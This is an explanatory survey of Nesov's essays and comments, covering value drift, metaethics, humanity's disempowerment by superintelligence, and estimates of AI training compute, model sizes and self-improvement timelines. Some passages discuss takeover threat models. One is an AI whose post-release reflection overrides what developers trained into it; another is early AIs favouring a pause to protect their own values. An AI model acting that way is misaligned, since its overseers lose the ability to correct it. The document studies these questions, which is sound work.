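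The second step is easier to challenge. A world can only be optimised by some standard, and several commenters asked whose. "Our values" could mean those of modern, educated Westerners, or the much smaller core that nearly all human societies have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Modern Western values might change while that core stayed intact. One commenter thought Goertzel and Hanson had modern Western values in mind, while writers who worried about AI meant the shared core.

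Approval of change can also be one of our values. One commenter wrote that he wanted future decisions to be made by beings who had seen what the future was like, whether or not he was among them. Another noted that a utility function need not favour spreading itself to other agents, and that some would count such spreading as a bad outcome. For people with such values, a future run by agents who disagree with them is not necessarily a loss. Nesov's argument therefore also depends on our values being mostly about what the world contains and only a little about who gets to decide. This is plausible for values such as the absence of torture, but much less so for tastes in art or ways of living.

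The second commenter also feared the effects of Nesov's view, arguing that if every intelligent species put the survival of its own values first, each would accept a greater risk of destroying all life to protect those values. This is a serious worry about how people would act on the argument, but it doesn't refute the argument, since someone can regard a compromise as a partial loss and still prefer it to a war.

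Lastly, people revise even their deepest values for reasons. One commenter's ancestors condemned lending at interest, and he believed they would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work today. Another pointed out that puberty had already changed everyone's values, and asked who would want to reverse it. The first example is stronger because the ancestors would be judging by their own values with better information. Adults approve of puberty using the values it gave them, and almost any change in values would pass that test.

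### Drift and development

The ancestors' case suggests a distinction that *Value Deathism* left implicit. Values drift when something changes them regardless of whether the people who hold them would approve. They develop when those people would endorse the change if they understood it. One commenter suggested that Nesov objected only to drift. On that reading, "our values" would mean what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more and had thought longer.

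The commenter arguing with Nesov rejected this peace offer. He wanted values to keep changing with every person born and every digital mind copied, as musical tastes do, and did not expect careful thinkers to converge. Nesov replied that good changes in values are very hard to arrange and would probably require oversight by a single power with no rivals. He added that with such a power in place, there would probably be better things to make than agents with different values.

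They also disagreed about whether statements about what one ought to do can be true. Nesov drew an analogy with factual beliefs. When new evidence shows you that an earlier belief could have been better, you can expect further corrections before you know what they are. Similarly, you can look back on a choice and see that you should have chosen differently. He took this to show that there is something to be right or wrong about before anyone knows the answer. But a person whose values had merely drifted would also look back on the change with approval. The argument therefore needs a way to tell correction from drift, which Nesov did not supply.

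### Metaethics for Friendly AI

In 2011, LessWrong users discussed what metaethics a Friendly AI would need, meaning an AI that reliably acts well by human values. Dai understood Yudkowsky to mean that "right" refers to the morality a person would hold after hearing all the arguments, to the extent that morality is coherent. Dai objected that it might not be coherent, in which case "right" would refer to nothing and an AI built to do what is right would do nothing. He argued that the correct theory, whatever it is, must do at least as well as his current preferences.

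Nesov took this as a test for any metaethics. He regarded metaethical theories, and decision theories too, as tools for self-improvement that can be useless, giving no help in working out what should be done, or wrong, recommending things that clearly should not be done. By this test, an AI that finds no coherent volition and shuts down is useless but not wrong, since people would still have their own minds to fall back on. This makes shutting down a reasonable safeguard in a plan for building an AI, but it doesn't answer Dai's question of what "right" means if the extrapolation fails.

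Nesov then gave up his long-held hope of extracting a "preference" from people and giving it to an AI to optimise. He now thought that an agent can use everything else it has to judge any explicit principle it follows, including its preference and even its logic. For example, an agent might be able to switch to a way of reasoning that finds useful facts much faster but has a tiny extra chance of being inconsistent. It would refuse if it cared only about correctness, but it ought to accept if the gain is large enough, so even the rule "avoid contradictions" is open to judgement.

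Nesov concluded that nobody can know exactly what they care about. People can only devise fallible rules for working it out, and a Friendly AI would be another such rule. One commenter thought Nesov had "driven off a cliff", since a finite mind with a complete description of itself could know what it valued, apart from any mathematics it had not yet done. The commenter gave the example of an AI whose only task is to prove Goldbach's conjecture, and said it surely wouldn't be confused about morality. Nesov replied that it would still have to decide whether to turn the Sun into computers, when to risk damaging its own hardware and what counts as actually proving the conjecture. These are real difficulties, but only the last concerns what the goal is rather than how to reach it.

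Another commenter asked how anyone could design good rules without a precise statement of what the rules are for. Nesov said that people would have to start from the rules they already have, knowing that those rules are fallible. The commenter replied that this only described everyone's present situation and was hardly a metaethics. Nesov agreed that it described the present situation, and thought that admitting this was better than inventing an explanation.

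Nesov's rough idea was that groups of simulated humans could study the problem for up to 50 years, then start afresh and pass on only their writings, while other groups filtered out ideas that had spread merely as fads. Dai doubted that long reflection was safe, and asked whose method Nesov would use if they disagreed. Nesov answered that he would think about the problem more. This is consistent with his view, but it assumes that more thinking helps, which was part of what Dai had questioned.

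Slepnev drew a more deflationary lesson in *What are the leftover questions of metaethics?*, where he credited Nesov with the idea that the brain has no single "morality core", only many different reasons for action that share a name. He asked what would then be left to study except how these reasons vary between people. A commenter replied that logicians don't rank arguments by how many people they convince, and that metaethics is worth studying only if it can also judge moral arguments by something other than their popularity. Nesov's view requires this too, because he held that "right" is a standard that people and their theories can fall short of.

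### People as more than agents

Both the formal definition and the 2011 comments treat a person as an agent trying to do what is right. In a comment written by the end of 2022, Nesov questioned whether people should be agents at all. An agent is a means of making the world fit some values, and it need not be valuable itself. Someone who gives up everything for a cause is an instrument of their values "rather than an incarnation of them". This makes a good future less dependent on humanity optimising perfectly. People could have lives worth protecting without pursuing anything very consistently, if something else keeps the world safe for them.

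In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov considered what happens if that something else is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity. He argued that humanity would probably survive and live well, but would lose almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies it could otherwise reach. Even slight concern for people might be enough for them to survive, because keeping them alive would take very little of such an AI's resources. That concern would also have to last, so the AIs would have to prevent their own values from drifting.

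Nesov's standard for a good future had become more permissive. He counted as "the future of humanity" whatever grows out of present civilisation, even if it eventually contains no biological humans. Alien AIs belong to it only if humanity's successors understand them and, on reflection, endorse them. He also thought that a superintelligence could let weaker minds make their own decisions, and that their values need not all agree. This answers much of the objection that *Value Deathism* would freeze one set of values for ever. He still considers it a loss if humanity's successors can never grow beyond a small, fixed allowance of matter.

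Commenters doubted that slight concern would be enough. One thought that a little less concern would lead to extinction and a little more to real power-sharing. Another noted that the sunlight Earth needs would be about as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and that billionaires don't hand everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than any one person, but agreed that the argument fails unless the AIs care about humanity to some degree. He also acknowledged that a stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The future of humanity would survive this by his definition, so meeting the definition does little to protect any particular person.

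He favoured a long pause in AI development because even a 1,000-year delay would be a small loss on a cosmic scale. He also replied to the objection that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Nearly all such dangers are man-made, he argued, and a world able to enforce a pause could probably control them too. This is only partly convincing, because advanced AI needs large, visible data centres, while a small laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous virus.

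Nesov thought the first AIs to match humans might want a pause too, because a more capable successor might not share their values. One commenter disagreed because he saw no reason for an AI to prefer its current values to the better ones of a smarter successor. This is close to the attitude Nesov had criticised in Goertzel and Hanson.

In another short note, Nesov wrote that an AI takeover begins when an AI takes over its own mind. Developers can shape how a model behaves now more easily than they can shape its reflective equilibrium, the views it would settle on after thinking them through. While a model's weights are frozen, its present behaviour prevails over those views, but if it keeps learning after release, its own reflection might override what its developers trained into it. Nesov wants reflection to guide humanity's values, but an AI that starts from different values could reflect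 just as carefully and reach values people would never endorse.

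## Estimates of training compute, data and model size

How soon an AI could begin to override its training depends partly on how fast AI improves. Since late 2024, much of Nesov's writing has covered one source of that improvement, the amount of computation used in training. Companies rarely publish this figure for their best models, so he estimates it from reports about their hardware.

### Counting operations

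A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number it can do each second. Nesov multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. In 2025 he assumed 40% of full speed and 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds. For 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this gives

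100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9,200,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Nesov's estimate of training compute is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with a run of about three months. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 each used roughly this much.

The chip speeds are public, but the other inputs are less certain. His figure of 24,000 chips for GPT-4 comes from rumours and an estimate by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. Speed also depends on numerical precision. The speed above is for 16-bit numbers (BF16), and the same chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8).

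Even when a company publishes some training figures, estimating the rest can take guesswork. OpenAI disclosed that training its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of H100 time. Nesov assumed 8-bit training at 40% of the chips' full speed, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training takes about six FLOPs per token (a word or part of a word) for each active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses for that token). With 5.1 billion active parameters, Nesov inferred, the model had trained on about 190 trillion tokens. If OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, the estimate falls by half.

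### The forecast of May 2025

Nesov used these estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (May 2025) to argue that training compute could not keep growing at its current pace much longer.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Possible training run (FLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
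| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projected | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

The first system trained GPT-4, and the third is a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Speed grew about 160-fold between them, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Some of the growth came from better hardware, since a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. Most came from spending, which was growing by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was just about plausible, but that nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

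Once spending stops rising, only the factor of 1.4 remains. From 2022 to 2028 compute would have grown about 2,000-fold. To repeat that at 1.4 times a year takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

which is about 2050.

Several commenters thought 1.4 was too low. One pointed to Nvidia's profit margins, which would shrink in a weaker market. Nesov calculated that removing them would save at most about 60% of a system's cost, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter looked at chip supply. If production grows 1.3 times a year and computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.2 times, total computing power grows 1.56 times a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete by about 2045. Nesov accepted 2045 after a calculation of his own, in which the largest AI companies slowly grow richer and can afford an $840 billion system by 2050. But he didn't expect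 a smooth path, and predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s.

A third objection, by contrast, implied a worse slowdown. If spending on chips levels off, chipmakers will have less to spend on research, and hardware may not keep improving even at 1.4 times a year. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but saw little sign that research budgets had driven the earlier trend. The exact date is unreliable, since a small change in the growth rate moves it by five years. The central claim is more reliable, because spending that more than doubles every year has to slow down fairly soon.

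### Running out of text

Nesov's second argument was that text would run out at about the same time. Researchers at DeepMind had found that training makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later measured 40 for its much larger Llama 3. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They learn more from the same compute but need more text. A model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a model that uses them all, or about 240 based on Meta's figure.

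By the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs at this ratio would train a model with about 1.7 trillion active parameters and need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, most of them unfiltered. The largest training sets companies had disclosed contained 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Training on the same text about five times is nearly as good as having five times as much text, so 40 trillion tokens could stand in for 200 trillion. The run projected for 2028 would need 1,400 trillion.

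One commenter noted that the experiments on repetition used fewer than a trillion tokens, and suspected that larger datasets already repeat the same facts in different words. Nesov replied that the known returns on extra data already reflect this kind of repetition. He added that repeating good text can work better than adding bad text. In one experiment, a model did better when trained twice on the best half of a dataset than when trained on the whole of it. The data shortage is therefore more a growing difficulty than a hard limit, especially if companies can also use video or AI-written text.

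### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

If pretraining slows down, other kinds of training may take over. The main candidate in 2025 was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. Nesov doubted that RLVR could create abilities the pretrained model lacked.

His main evidence was an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Models did better after RLVR when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. RLVR seemed to make a model find its good answers more reliably without giving it new ones. Longer RLVR training didn't increase the number of attempts the original model needed to catch up, so its score at that point might be a ceiling for the trained model. A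 commenter mentioned a theorem-proving model that was still improving at 8,192 attempts. Nesov answered that only a comparison with the same model before RLVR would settle the question, and he expected an answer by 2028.

He changed his mind much sooner, after a fairly small model trained in this way reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then wrote that RLVR did more than draw out existing abilities and was probably enough to teach deep skills. AI has since proved major theorems that had been open for decades, and the pretrained models seem very unlikely to have produced those proofs within a few hundred attempts. The experiment's result may well hold for the short training runs it tested, but Nesov's worry about a ceiling was wrong.

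### How large a model can be

A company also has to run its model for customers, and in 2026 Nesov worked out how large a model the available hardware could serve. To produce a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 Blackwell chips into a scale-up system, which works almost as one machine and has about 14 terabytes of fast memory. A company can spread a larger model over several racks, each of which does part of the work and passes the result to the next, but every extra rack adds a delay.

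Nesov wanted each user to get up to 80 tokens a second. He assumed that a model can produce three tokens in each pass through its parameters, using a technique that guesses ahead, so a pass may take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds (ms). A GB200 chip takes 24 ms to read all its memory. Half of the memory holds parameters, so a request waits 12 ms for them at each rack. The other half holds saved results from the conversations in progress. With *N* racks working on different batches of requests, each rack reads only 1/*N* of its saved results for any one batch, which adds 12 ms over the whole journey. The limit is therefore

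12*N* + 12 ≤ 37.5,

which allows two racks. Half of their combined memory is about 14 terabytes, and at 4 bits per parameter that holds about 27 trillion parameters.

The newer GB300 rack has more memory, 20 terabytes, but takes 36 ms to read it, so the model has to fit on one rack and the limit falls to 20 trillion parameters. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reads its memory in 13 ms, which allows four racks and 83 trillion parameters. These are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out most of the computing and networking time. Some designs spread a model over many racks without passing work from one rack to the next in sequence, but Nesov doubted that they would stay fast enough for the largest models.

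The actual size also depends on training compute. For a 2026 model, Nesov estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, enough to train 1.3 trillion active parameters at 120 tokens per active parameter. If one parameter in eight is active, the model has about 10 trillion in total. For 2028, he estimated 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, with one parameter in 30 active. Such a model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, but he assumed that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist. He split this 4.5-fold shortage evenly between a model 2.1 times larger and 2.1 passes through the data, which gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

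The 24-fold increase in parameters comes with only about a 15-fold increase in compute. The rule for splitting the shortage is based on experiments with around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about two billion times less than the 2028 run, and Nesov acknowledged that these experiments were not very convincing at the scale he cared about.

By autumn 2026 Nesov had a simpler summary, in which each tenfold increase in model size takes twice as long as the one before. Models of about 2 trillion parameters became practical in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and he expected 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. He estimated from hardware and prices, not published sizes, that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have 10 to 20 trillion parameters.

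The size limits also help answer a critic who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that pretraining had stalled. The critic said that OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice GPT-4's training compute almost three years later, and that OpenAI had quickly withdrawn the much larger GPT-4.5. Nesov calculated that the compute available for 2024 models was enough for 4.2 trillion parameters, but that the servers of the time could handle only about 1.3 trillion at a reasonable speed. The critic replied that this explains the stall but doesn't show that there wasn't one. That is fair, but a stall caused by a lack of suitable servers should end when they arrive, and this one did end if Nesov is right about the sizes of the 2026 models.

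### Wrong turns over products

Nesov's guesses about particular products have been less reliable than his calculations. In early 2025 he expected GPT-5 no earlier than the end of that year, if OpenAI kept using about 100 times more compute for each whole-number version. OpenAI released it sooner, and Nesov later concluded that it was the older GPT-4o model with added RLVR.

In April 2026 he argued that GPT-5.5 was probably not the model OpenAI had code-named Spud, because according to a report a month earlier, Spud had only just finished pretraining. GPT-5.5 was in fact Spud, and Gwern Branwen's *'GPT-5.5' directory* lists an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, under that name. Nesov corrected himself and inferred that OpenAI had no model as large as Anthropic's Mythos. He had judged GPT-5.5's size partly from its price, which was close to that of Anthropic's smaller Opus. He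 later allowed that GPT-5.5 might be as large as Mythos, since a high profit margin can make price a poor guide to a model's true cost.

He also changed his view of Nvidia's plans several times. In spring 2026 he speculated that Nvidia would link eight racks into one system in time for 2027, then withdrew this after SemiAnalysis reported otherwise. He based his 2028 estimate on a larger rack called Kyber, which was later rumoured to be delayed. Nvidia then confirmed an eight-rack system for its 2028 hardware. He estimates that this system has about 110 terabytes of memory, the same as the Kyber rack, so his projection of about 200 trillion parameters did not change. This was partly luck, because his projections depend heavily on one company's plans.

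### How the slowdown moved

In autumn 2025 Nesov moved the forecast slowdown up to 2027, because the data centres that OpenAI had announced seemed too small. Staying on trend required a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, and he now expected 2 gigawatts. He later pushed the slowdown back because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to be especially fast with 8-bit numbers. He concluded that companies could train even their largest models with 8-bit numbers, so 2 gigawatts would do the work he had expected from 5.

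By summer 2026, in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, he expected compute growth to slow somewhat from about 2028 and much more from about 2032. In 2025 he had thought money would be the first limit, but he now thought it would be the supply of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Transistors barely shrink any more, so the world's output of computing power can't grow much faster than the number of these machines. A commenter replied that chipmakers would learn from the current shortage and build more factories, and that Google and Chinese companies would add to the supply. More factories would help only if chipmakers could also get the machines to fill them.

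*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which starts from the fact that larger projects take longer. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for the next, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster is delayed from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate applies to a company's total compute, and the largest training runs can keep growing for another year or two if they take a bigger share of it. Epoch AI also notes that xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, so a determined company can sometimes build faster than usual.

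Nesov's estimate of training compute at the end of the decade is close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs would probably be feasible by 2030. Nesov estimates 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs for a 2031 model trained on hardware built by the end of 2030.

### Self-improvement and continual learning

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* is mainly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. Nesov expects it to begin with a routine form he calls prosaic RSI. An AI would find gaps in its own skills, write automatically marked practice problems to fill them, and train its successor on the results. He estimated that 1 gigawatt of computing power, running for three months at a cost of about $3 billion, could train a model on a billion such problems, more than people could ever write by hand. He first expected prosaic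 RSI to begin between 2028 and 2032, but GPT-6 Astra impressed him enough that he now thinks the first prototypes could appear in 2027.

Nesov thinks that, contrary to the usual view, prosaic recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not rapidly leave humanity behind, because the AI would reason quickly but learn slowly. A model may think hundreds of times faster than a person, but it has to wait weeks or months for its successor to finish training to gain a deep new skill, such as playing chess well. Most inventions build on earlier ones, so an AI that can't absorb one invention before it attempts the next will not get far ahead of human researchers.

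Shorter training cycles would require far more compute, which is scarce after 2032. In Nesov's scenario, AI makes robots generally useful by 2030–2034, and by 2034–2039 robots are building robots on the scale of human industry. If their output then doubles every year, ten doublings multiply the supply of compute about 1,000-fold by 2044–2050. Training cycles become 1,000 times shorter, and superintelligence follows if it hasn't arrived already.

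The 20 years is an upper bound, as Nesov explained in the comments under *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* after several readers took it as a prediction. He also gave a 50% chance of takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to superintelligence, by 2032. The bound holds only if robots multiply much faster than any industry of that size has grown, and if no war or ban intervenes. One commenter suggested that AI could instead find ways to train equally good models with far less compute, since small test runs are easy to score. Nesov maintained that better research judgement doesn't help much if a model can learn from the results only when its successor is trained. But training with less compute would also shorten each cycle, so the commenter's objection seems stronger than he allowed.

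Continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its release, could overturn the whole forecast. Nesov distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a model can use a much longer record of its past work, which might make it more useful without giving it deep new skills. In the strong form, a model updates its own parameters as it works, as thoroughly as RLVR does now and without damaging what it already knows. It could then absorb its inventions as fast as it made them. Researchers have worked on this problem for a long time, and Nesov thinks they might need another 15 years or might solve it at any moment.

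He also thinks the computing power of 2026 would be enough for such an AI to improve itself very quickly. This complicates the long pause that he favours, because a limit on new hardware would slow the robots but not the AI's self-improvement. He wrote that preventing this would probably require the world to cut computing power below its 2026 level or develop a cultural taboo against this kind of research.
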